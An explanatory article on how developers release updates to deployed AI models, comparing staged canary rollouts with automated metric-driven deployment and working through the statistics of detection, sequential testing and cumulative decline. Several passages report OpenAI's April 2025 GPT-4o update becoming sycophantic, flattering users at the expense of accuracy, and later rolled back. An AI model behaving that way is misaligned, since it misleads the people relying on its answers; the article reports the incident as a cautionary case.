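# Releasing updates to deployed AI models: staged release compared with rapid metric-driven deployment

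## What a model update is and how it reaches users

A model update is any change to the behavior of an AI model that people are already using. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on remote servers, so an update takes effect the next time somebody sends a message, without any installation. The same arrangement has long let internet companies change their products quickly, and Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* reports up to 70 launches a week. AI developers update their main models less often, but still frequently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to one model, GPT‑4o, in about its first year.

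Developers release updates in two broad ways. In a staged release, they give the update to a growing share of users and decide at each step whether to continue or stop. In metric-driven deployment, they ship it as soon as automated measurements pass preset limits, without anyone making a separate judgement. The two approaches are not opposites, although people often argue about them as if they were.

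In an older sense, "staged release" means publishing a model in increasing sizes, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT‑2. OpenAI began with a version of 124 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), had reached 774 million by August, and held back the largest version in case partners' findings or malicious use changed the plan. It released that version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Anyone could download and keep each published model, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw an update.

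### What can change

The most obvious part of a model to update is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. OpenAI produces new weights by training a base model on example responses written by humans or existing models, then running reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, among other things, and how much each signal counts affects the resulting model. Engineers often test many small adjustments to this process separately and then combine them into one candidate. A new set of weights therefore usually reflects several changes, which can interact in ways the separate tests could not reveal.

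Many updates don't change the model's weights. Some change only the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can edit in minutes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a January 2026 edit that made GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational by default. That April, Anthropic made a smaller edit to Claude Code, its programming tool. The new line told the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words, and its final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed lines of the prompt to test the effect of each, and found that this one had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. They removed it four days after its release.

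Default settings matter because most people never change them. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium, because long waits were making the program look frozen. Users could switch back, but most did not, even after the company added notices and a selector to the screen. Anthropic restored the old default in April. Some updates are accidental. When OpenAI shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT‑5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, it also shortened a third, "Extended", and did not correct the mistake until 4 February.

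An update can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, because the software around the model controls what information it receives. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits. A change in March 2026 was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful.

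Safety filters and routing rules can have a similar effect. OpenAI's router had been sending the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. In October 2025, it began sending some of those parts to an updated GPT‑5 Instant instead. For GPT‑6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes monitoring that checks the model's work as an agent and can stop a conversation for review.

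The lowest layer is the serving system, the chips and code that run the weights. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks from the more likely ones, so errors in the arithmetic cause errors in the text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a misconfigured server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and how a routing fault sent short requests to servers meant for very long ones. Many changes to the serving system are meant only to increase speed. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT‑5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights, according to its *Changelog*.

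Changing one line in a system prompt can affect a language model's answers on any subject, because the same weights and system prompt are used for all of them. In most software, an engineer can alter the billing page without touching the search box, but an instruction meant to make a model less chatty can also make it worse at writing code. Small changes also matter because they reach so many people. Some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default could not suit them all. OpenAI had expected that month's GPT‑4o update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that no launch is small.

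### One update, step by step

In May 2025, OpenAI published an unusually complete description of its release process. Most of the steps are common across the industry, but the same post announced changes to the process, so the description applies only to that time.

The developer starts with offline evaluations, which are tests run on stored prompts before any user sees the model. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company called them a proxy for how useful the model would be. A proxy metric is a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for what the developer wants.

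Safety evaluations were stricter because they were launch gates, meaning a bad result could stop the launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, but OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For frontier models, it added tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

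OpenAI's staff then reviewed each candidate qualitatively, in what they called "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, the company's written account of intended behaviour, spent significant time talking to each candidate to find what the automated tests might miss. OpenAI admitted that this involved taste as well as judgement.

A candidate that reached this stage went into a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users got the new version and others kept the old one. OpenAI compared the groups on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

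Many developers first release an update to a canary, a small group of users or servers, though OpenAI's post does not list this as a separate step. In 2025, Anthropic said its usual process included deploying to small canary groups, along with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers compare the canary with a control, which is the rest of the service. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the system pauses the release and rolls it back, or alerts a person.

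A canary release works much like an A/B test, and Google considers it effectively one, but the two have different purposes. Developers run an A/B test to learn whether the new version is better, and *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, notes that gathering enough data can take days. A canary release is meant to show whether something has broken, and developers want that answer within minutes or hours.

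The update is then released more widely. OpenAI began releasing its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. More recently, it has often released updates to some subscription tiers before others. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT‑6 began reaching Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers in the Chat tab on 7 October 2026, with free users due to follow a day later. Releasing by subscription limits how many people encounter a fault at first, but it makes a poor experiment because paying customers probably use the product differently from free users.

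Some developers hold a rollout at one level for a fixed time, called a soak period, to catch problems that take time to appear. The Claude Code bug could affect only people who returned to a session after leaving it for an hour, so a canary of a few minutes would have caught few of them. Anthropic has since promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might come at the expense of the model's intelligence.

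The last step, if an update goes wrong, is a rollback, which returns users to the previous version and can take time. OpenAI's April 2025 update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the effect, then began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4‑mini, less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

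### Three separate choices

A developer can decide separately how many users get an update at once, how long each step lasts, and what evidence can stop the release. People debating release speed tend to treat these as one decision.

The share of traffic that receives an update limits how much damage a fault can do. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If it is released everywhere, 20% of all requests fail, but if it is released only to a canary, a trial group that here receives 5% of traffic, the figure is 1%. This reduction doesn't depend on who reviews the results or how good their judgment is. However, a 5% canary for a chatbot with 500 million weekly users would still reach 25 million people.

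How long a canary runs depends partly on how often the developer ships. Google's engineers advise running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries make each other's results harder to interpret, so a team that releases daily cannot give each one a week. Heavy traffic partly makes up for a short canary, because the service gathers a representative sample sooner. But a short canary can still miss a fault that appears only at peak load, or only after a user has worked with the model for several weeks. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, has run a cycle of about five hours from user feedback to a new version, which leaves little time to observe each version.

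Language models differ most from ordinary web services in the evidence needed to tell whether an update is working well. Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. For a simple web service, the best are error codes and response times. But a chatbot can give terrible advice promptly and without an error code. To catch that, a developer needs other evidence, such as user ratings, scores from an automated grader, changes in usage, or the opinion of someone who has spent a day with the model. The developer must also decide which of these can block a launch. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but the company was free to overrule them and launched it anyway.

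A metric-driven process can be fully staged. A pipeline may send an update to 5% of traffic, compare error rates, and widen or reverse the release without human involvement. *Canary Release* credits the company IMVU with pioneering one such system, which monitored business metrics and automatically rolled back a release if they showed a statistically significant regression. The release proceeded in steps, with no human judgement at the point of decision. A process can also rely on human judgement without being staged. A panel may spend a week reviewing a candidate, approve it, and ship it to every user overnight.

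The dispute is mostly about whether a reviewer's sense that something is wrong, unsupported by any metric, should hold back an update that has passed every measurement. Hardly anyone defends exposing all users at once when a smaller start is possible. Even Google's engineers, who want to ship as quickly as their reliability targets allow, recommend canary releases. A person needs days where an automated check may need minutes, so a developer that gives reviewers a veto also limits how often it can ship.

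### Version pinning

Businesses that build products on a model can choose when to move to a new version, unlike ordinary chatbot users. They reach the model through an API, an interface by which one program calls another, and can request a particular dated copy, or snapshot, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13. This is called version pinning. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that behaviour can change between snapshots and advises customers to pin a version and run their own evaluations. Customers can instead use a rolling name, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, which points to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updates chat-latest regularly and recommends other models for production use.

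In 2023, OpenAI said it offered the choice because performance might get worse on some tasks, even though most of its metrics had improved in the new version. A user quotes the passage in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. An update that is better on average can still be worse for a particular customer, and that customer is well placed to find out.

Pinning gives the customer all three choices, but only temporarily and only in part. OpenAI plans to shut down that GPT‑5.1 snapshot on 1 April 2027, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows about three months' notice for two chat models that the company retired in August 2026. The system behind a model name can also change while the name stays the same. Three days after releasing GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both handled images, kept their names, and advised customers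 who send images to rerun their evaluations.

### The case for each side

Those who favour fast, metric-driven release argue that every day a fix waits for review, people using the old version keep getting worse answers. Frequent releases are also smaller, so when one breaks something, engineers know where to look and can undo it easily. Reviewers can sample only a small fraction of what millions of people ask, and no test environment quite matches real use, so the quickest way to learn how a model behaves is to give it to a few users and measure. Reviewers may also be unreliable, because someone who finds a model "off" may have spotted a real fault or may simply dislike a tone that most users would welcome, and often cannot tell which. A researcher writing in the newsletter Interconnects describes the struggle to convince oneself that a model is good or bad, and adds that relying on qualitative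 judgement feels risky. A preset limit on a metric at least applies equally to every candidate, and anyone with the records can check afterwards whether the team kept to it.

People who want human reviewers to be able to veto an update argue that metrics cover only the faults somebody thought of in advance. An update can change a model's manner in a way nobody has yet named and still pass every test, because none of the tests measures that change. Many metrics are proxies, and developers often train the model on the same quantities they later use to judge it. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model scores better but serves them worse. Releasing the update gradually doesn't solve this, since a metric that misses a fault at 1% of users will probably miss it at 100%. An experienced reviewer can notice a strange habit in an afternoon without having defined it beforehand,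 though the review delays the release by a few days. Rollback restores the old model, but it can't reverse decisions users have already made on the new one's advice. Small, frequent updates may make matters worse in one respect, because each can change the model's character too little to cross a limit, and nobody compares the tenth version with the first.

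## The statistics of gradual exposure

A canary release can reveal only the faults that occur in the traffic it receives. Detecting a rare fault can take more traffic than many products have. Waiting for the evidence also delays the benefits to users if the update turns out to be good.

### What a canary can detect

Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n conversations contain no example is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3, so a developer needs about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A fault that appears in 1 of 10,000 conversations therefore requires about 30,000 conversations, and one that appears in 1 in a million requires about three million.

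Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" in reverse. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. When a trial reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a canary release with no detected problems.

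More often the old model already shows the behaviour now and then, and the developer wants to know whether the update has made it more common. This takes far more data, because chance moves the count in both groups. Call the old rate p0 and the new rate p1. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real rise 80% of the time (its "power"). To meet both conditions, the real difference has to be about 2.8 times the typical random error in the measured difference: 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power. When both rates are small, each group needs

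n ≈ 7.84 (p0 + p1) / (p1 − p0)²

conversations. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations and rises by half, that comes to about 784,000 per group.

This calculation assumes a perfect detector. In practice the developer relies on a classifier, a second model that reads conversations and flags the bad ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000, most flags are false, which makes a real increase harder to detect. The required sample rises to about 7.1 million conversations per group, or nearly 27 million if the classifier also misses half the real cases. Improving the classifier can therefore shorten a canary more than extra traffic would.

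Whether these numbers are large depends on how many people use the product. With 500 million weekly users, a 1% canary contains five million people. If each of them has one conversation a week, the canary collects 784,000 conversations in just over a day and 7.1 million in about ten days. At the same rate, a 1% canary for a product with 100,000 weekly users would need 15 years to collect 784,000. The requirement falls somewhat, to about 470,000 conversations in the canary, because the 99% of traffic still on the old version provides a much larger control group. But a small developer still can't measure a modest change in a rare behaviour this way.

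The formula also treats conversations as independent, which they aren't. Ten conversations with someone who brings the same problem to a chatbot every day are likely to be similar, so they provide less information than ten with different people. If each user has m conversations and the correlation between them is ρ, the developer should multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 784,000 to about 1.5 million. A faulty server creates a similar problem because it can spoil thousands of conversations at once.

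Finally, the formula assumes that the rate stays the same during and after the canary, so it doesn't cover the slow faults that soak periods are meant to catch.

### Harm against delay

Suppose a developer releases every update to all users at once and takes three days to notice and reverse a bad one, so each user spends three days with the bad version. If the developer had first held the update at 1% of users for seven days and found the fault there, the average exposure would have been 0.07 days per user, and this canary stage would have prevented 2.93 days of exposure per user. If the update is good, the canary delays it by a week for 99% of users, an average loss of 6.93 days of benefit per user.

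Let q be the probability that an update is bad, c the daily harm a bad one does to a user, and b the daily gain from a good one. The canary comes out ahead when 2.93qc exceeds 6.93(1 − q)b, that is, when

c/b > 2.37 (1 − q)/q.

If one update in eight is bad, the daily harm has to be more than 16.6 times the daily benefit for staged release to be the better choice. This threshold favours fast release more than advocates of caution might expect. An irritating change of tone probably doesn't reach it. A fault that damages 1 conversation in 10,000 has to be grave to cause that much harm per user on average.

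Most of the downside comes from the length of the wait, though, which a developer can change. The table keeps q at one in eight and assumes that each canary gives the correct result.

| Canary | User-days of exposure if the update is bad | User-days of benefit lost if it is good | Harm-to-benefit ratio above which the canary pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 7 days | 0.07 | 6.93 | 16.6 |
| 1% for 1 day | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.3 |
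| 50% for 2 days | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10% for 14 days | 1.4 | 12.6 | 55 |

The one-day canary looks best, but it works only if a day at 1% is enough to find the fault, which can be checked with the sample-size formula. The last two rows come from an example in *SQR*, an account by Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) of how LinkedIn releases changes to its site. They imagine a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Two days at 50% would be enough to detect the loss, while two weeks at 10% would lose more money without detecting it, even though it seems more cautious.

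An even split is much quicker because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. For the same total traffic, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of users who get the new version. A 1% canary therefore needs about 25 times the traffic of an even split to measure an average equally well. Running the test for longer doesn't make up for a small share. At LinkedIn, running a test for more than a week added very little precision for almost all metrics. When Xu and colleagues asked staff whether 5% for two weeks or 10% for one week was more likely to give a statistically significant result, most wrongly chose two weeks at 5%.

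Their advice is to use small steps only to rule out serious harm, then move quickly to an even split and stay there for at least a week to measure. This made sense for a company that was spending about six days on each of four steps, whatever their size. It suits a chatbot with 500 million users less well, because an even split puts 250 million people on an unproven version.

Two of the assumptions are more doubtful than the rest. One is that the canary detects every bad update. If it detects only half of them, and the rest reach everyone and do three days of damage, the threshold for the week-long canary roughly doubles, to 34. Even when a fault is serious, there is little reason to run a canary that can't detect it.

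The other assumption is that harm stops at rollback. If a bad update instead does lasting damage at first use, as bad advice can, only the number of people exposed matters, so fast rollback can't replace a small first group. The canary cuts that number by 99%. With q at one in eight, the canary is worthwhile whenever the average lasting harm per user exceeds 49 days of the benefit from a good update.

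### Looking at the results more than once

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for one harmless update in twenty if the team checks the results once, at a time chosen beforehand. But during a release, engineers check the dashboard every hour, or software checks it every minute, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

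*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a survey research paper, uses a simulation to show how much repeated checking can raise the false positive rate. The simulated respondents had no real preferences, and the software ran a test after every tenth respondent, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests far exceeded their nominal 5% false positive rate, while a test built for continuous checking stayed below 5%.

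Repeated checks can also give false reassurance. A team that checks daily and expands the release on the first day the risk appears low will expand more bad updates than it intended.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) drew on older work on sequential testing to give A/B tests p-values that remain correct whenever the user decides to stop. One way to build such tests is through betting, which *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) applies to model updates. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the update is harmless. The old and new versions have equal numbers of users, so if the claim is true, each flagged conversation is equally likely to come from either version. The bets are then fair, and the gambler can't expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning the dollar into 20 is at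 most 1 in 20 if the update is harmless. The team can therefore check the gambler's money as often as it likes and stop the release if the total reaches 20 dollars, while keeping the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

Suppose the gambler bets a fifth of the money on each flag coming from the new version. If the behaviour has risen by half, 60% of flags come from the new version, and the money reaches 20 dollars after about 150 flags on average. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes roughly 600,000 conversations per group. If the behaviour has become ten times as common, it takes about 20 flags, or about 20,000 conversations per group. The main attraction for a release team is that a severe fault stops the release early, even if no one guessed its size in advance.

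Companies already use sequential tests in production. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix monitors canaries continuously and lets software stop a bad release automatically. The tests can compare whole distributions as well as averages, so a developer can specify, for instance, that delays must not increase anywhere in the range. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe a similar service that Adobe sells, which they tried on thousands of real experiments.

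Sequential tests stop as soon as the data allow, but they can't speed up a fault that takes time to appear. A memory leak, the standard example in ordinary software, gradually uses up a device's memory and crashes the program only when none remains. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) extends the method to delayed outcomes and users who join at different times. In a real canary with devices split evenly, the test detected a rise in out-of-memory errors almost immediately, but those errors occurred soon after the update. Outcomes at one month can't be analysed until someone has used the new version for a month, which requires a soak period.

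A sequential test still needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. LinkedIn's test can recommend expanding the release, stopping it, or waiting for another day of data. If the result is still to wait on the seventh day, the system recommends expanding. LinkedIn also accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding a release that was too risky, but only up to a 1% chance of wrongly holding one back. It considered this reasonable because it had other systems for catching bad experiments quickly.

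Xu and colleagues replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. It cleared 58% of them after one day at 5% exposure, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those verdicts. In the replay, the releases that went on to an even split reached it in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took. The rule is fast and consistent, but the replay could not test whether the changes it let through were harmless. A chatbot developer that copied the rule's default of expanding the release would ship any fault too subtle to detect within a week.

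Some updates have to be evaluated by people who read the answers. Zhou and colleagues try to minimise this labour. Their method tests whether an update has made a model more accurate, made it less accurate, or left its accuracy unchanged within a tolerance. A language model acting as judge first predicts which version answered each stored prompt correctly. People then label prompts one at a time to correct the judge's errors, and stop when the evidence is conclusive.

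Trying to save labels by having people check only the prompts on which the judge is unsure can backfire. If the judge is 99% confident that only the new version is right and turns out to be wrong, that one label has a large effect on the estimate, so the gambler has to bet cautiously throughout in case this happens. It is better to sample each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on two question-answering datasets, this plan needed fewer labels than every alternative. Under the more usual plan, the number of labels rose as the judge's accuracy improved from 93.3% to 99.9%.

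All of this assumes a stable comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have given little formal attention to canaries for models whose inputs are changing. A control group running at the same time corrects for changes that affect both versions equally, such as a surge of homework questions in September, but it can't help if the developer trained the new version on the unusual data.

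### Many guardrails at once

Developers usually track several guardrail metrics, measurements that must not get worse while the update improves something else. Each can set off a false alarm. With 20 independent guardrails tested at the 5% level, the probability that a harmless update sets off at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the metrics tend to move together, the probability is lower, but still higher than for a single test. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of metrics, which leaves 0.25% for each. This requires a sample about 1.9 times as large, which raises the 784,000 conversations to about 1.5 million.

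*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that each false alarm paused or reversed a deployment and lengthened the queue behind it, and that engineers stopped investigating checks that fired too often. Some checks were running on groups too small to give a meaningful reading, so Meta lets their owners skip them on the smallest canaries. Over a year of such repairs, the company's false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. The paper also warns against making checks so loose that they never fire and therefore catch nothing.

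Whether to correct for testing many metrics depends on how the developer combines them, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) work out for Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. The type of test also matters. A deterioration test stops the update only if there is significant evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test lets it through only if there is significant evidence that any loss is smaller than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. The two usually agree when there is plenty of data, but a small canary provides too little to show either, so the update passes the deterioration test and fails the non-inferiority test. A developer that reports "no significant regression" after a day at 1% may therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the update does harm.

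Schultzberg and colleagues show that if an update must pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail, each test can use the 5% level without correction for the number of tests. A harmful update is approved only if it wrongly passes on the metric it damages, and adding guardrails doesn't make that more likely. Adding guardrails does make harmless updates harder to approve. If each of 20 independent tests passes a harmless update 80% of the time, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. To approve 80% of harmless updates overall, the developer needs about 99% power on each metric, which takes a sample about two and a half times as large as 80% power does. A long list of strict guardrails can therefore block nearly every update unless the developer enlarges the canary as the list grows.

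LinkedIn, which monitors over a hundred metrics per experiment, compromises by using two stopping rules. For the few metrics most important to the experiment, a significant decline at the ordinary 5% level is enough to stop further expansion. For the rest, it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which for 100 metrics means that a decline blocks the release if its p-value is below 0.001. The procedure is automatic, except that someone has to choose the most important metrics.

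### An algorithm for choosing the next step

Most companies choose their release steps by habit. LinkedIn's staff used over 300 different sequences of steps in 2015. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that calculates each step from the results so far.

The developer starts by setting a harm budget B, a negative number that represents the largest total loss it will tolerate on a chosen metric, and a probability δ of overspending it. The cost of a stage is the sum, over everyone who received the update, of their outcome with it minus the outcome they would have had without it. Nobody can observe the second of these, so the algorithm estimates it from the control group. If R_T is the total after the last stage, the guarantee is

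P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ.

Before each stage, the algorithm takes that stage's share of δ, which is about 0.5% if δ is 5% and there are ten equal stages. It combines the developer's prior beliefs with the data so far to get a probability distribution for the average outcome under each version. From this it calculates the largest group that could receive the update while keeping the chance of exhausting the remaining budget within the stage's share. It never gives the update to more than half the users, the point at which the comparison is most precise, and if even the smallest group would be too risky, it gives the update to nobody. The calculation reduces to solving a quadratic equation, so it takes little compute.

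Li and colleagues ran simulations with 500 users per stage, a budget of 500 points, and very vague prior beliefs. With these settings, the formula allows 13 people in the first stage. If those 13 do no better or worse on average than the control group, it allows about 200 in the second stage and the full 250 in the third. The first stage is small almost entirely because so little is known about the update's effect, and a small amount of reassuring data removes most of the need for caution.

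In 5,000 simulated releases for each of four kinds of outcome data, Li and colleagues found that the algorithm overspent its budget about 1.2% of the time, against the 5% allowed. It failed to keep to the limit in a test where the new version got worse at every stage, because it predicts the next stage from the earlier ones. The guarantee also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users have. Li and colleagues then applied the method to a six-stage LinkedIn release, using individual data simulated from group statistics. The schedule that LinkedIn's staff had chosen by judgement roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it held back part of the budget for later stages.

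When the update is to a language model, the algorithm can miss rare harms. A fault that affects one person in ten has about a one-in-four chance of missing all 13 people in the first group, and a fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly not appear in the first three stages. The algorithm would then expand the release because the average looked fine. A developer could reduce this danger by starting from pessimistic prior beliefs, or by requiring the number of conversations given by the sample-size formula before each expansion. Even then, the algorithm would limit only the harm captured by the metric in the budget, which may measure the wrong thing. The algorithm also stops at half the users, so someone or something else has to approve the full launch.

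### Losses that add up

The calculations so far concern a single update, but small losses can add up over many updates. If each weekly update loses 1% of the current score, just within its non-inferiority margin, the model keeps 0.99^52, or 59%, of its original score after a year. With monthly updates it would keep 89%. This is the worst case, since real updates often improve the score.

Medical researchers call such a gradual decline "bio-creep". One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, a later trial shows the same for drug C compared with B, and nobody has compared C with A. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin at least partly to the original trials against placebo. Sloppy trials make bio-creep worse. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants take the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly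 accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the groups become more alike. An A/B test has the same weakness if some people use the old version on their phone and the new one on their laptop.

Software makes creep easier, because developers can update it easily and often. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program to an automatic approval system. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To win approval, a version had to be better on one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other.

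In one simulation, each proposal was slightly worse than the current version on one measure and better by a smaller amount on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each proposal. In another, proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final specificity and sensitivity under four policies.

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly getting worse | Proposals improving, then going up and down |
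|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| Compare with every version approved so far | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the latest approved version let quality fall by about seven points, even though every approval followed the rules. Comparing updates with a fixed reference stopped the decline. If the limit is always 1% below the original model's score, a hundred updates can't lower the score much more than one can, apart from testing errors.

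The second simulation shows that a fixed reference becomes less useful once the model has improved. By then the first version was so far behind that the policy accepted almost any later proposal, including ones that undid most of the progress. Comparing each proposal with every previously approved version avoided both failures but delayed good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average specificity over the run was 0.753 under this policy, 0.770 when the system compared only with the latest version, and 0.790 when it approved everything.

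A chatbot developer could keep its first version and its best one running and test each candidate against both on current prompts. This takes computing time and causes some delay, and the comparison covers only the qualities that the developer measures. In a few cases, LinkedIn does something similar with live users, leaving around 5% of them on the old version for over a month to see whether an early gain lasts.

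Even the strictest policy in the simulations could not limit errors forever without becoming very slow to approve improvements, because each test uses up some of the permitted risk. Feng and colleagues instead limited errors over a moving window of recent decisions, and suggested that experts might do a thorough review every couple of years while the automatic system approves updates in between. A model that changes weekly would go through about a hundred updates in two years, so it would need much more frequent reviews.

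## Experience with fast updates in software and medical devices

Software companies debated how quickly to release updates long before chatbots existed, and many concluded that teams can release often without breaking much. The best-known evidence for this comes from surveys.

### What the surveys measure

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. Its founders began surveying software workers in 2013, when many companies released software only once a year because they considered releases so dangerous. The early results suggested that several releases a day could be reasonable, and that small, frequent releases might even be more reliable.

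DORA used four measures of a team's performance for years, then added a fifth, rework rate. The table shows some of the answers in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025).

| Measure | What it records | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from finishing a code change to running it for users | 24% take less than a day |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases | 23% release at least daily |
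| Recovery time | Time to restore service after a bad release | 57% take less than a day |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that degrade service and need a fix | 38% put it above 16% |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned fixes for bugs users met | 47% put it above 16% |

Nearly 5,000 people answered DORA's survey between 13 June and 21 July 2025. DORA found most of them through blog posts, emails and social media, and asked them to share the survey. It also used a recruited panel to reach groups that would otherwise have had few respondents. DORA then sorted the answers into seven clusters based on speed, stability and other factors such as burnout and product quality.

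Two of these clusters, together about 40% of respondents, combined high speed with high stability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between the two is a "myth", which seems too strong given the other clusters. About 15% of respondents were on teams that released slowly and reliably, and 10% were on teams that did badly at both. DORA also cites a small, unstable cluster as a warning against speed without stability, but describes the same cluster as slow. The data show that fast teams can be stable and that releasing slowly does not guarantee stability.

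DORA's surveys can't show what would happen if a particular team sped up. Suppose one team has excellent automated tests, releases daily and breaks something in 5% of releases, while another has poor tests, releases monthly and breaks something in 20%. If both doubled their pace, each might see its failure rate rise by five percentage points. A survey would still find that the faster team was more stable, because good testing explains both its speed and its reliability. DORA tries to adjust for such common causes, but it has to decide in advance what they are, and it surveys people at only one point in time.

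A team with a lower failure rate can also cause users more trouble if it releases more often. A team that makes 50 releases a week and breaks 4% of them causes two failures a week, while a team that releases monthly and breaks 16% causes about two a year.

Self-reporting is another weakness. DORA itself cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools made developers 19% slower while the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient. Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, warned that the findings of its own 2026 survey reflected perceptions rather than data from the systems themselves, and that the correlations did not prove cause, according to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*.

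### AI-assisted programming and stability

In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work. DORA scored each person on how much they relied on AI, trusted it and turned to it by default. People with higher scores reported faster delivery, but also more failed releases and unplanned fixes. A year earlier, AI use was associated with slightly slower delivery and, as in 2025, greater instability.

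DORA found no evidence that unstable delivery was less damaging where people used more AI. It was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This result does not support a version of the argument, which supporters of fast release might make, that a team moving this quickly can repair its faults before they do much harm. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the pattern to the volume of changes, which can overwhelm a team that lacks strong automated tests and quick feedback.

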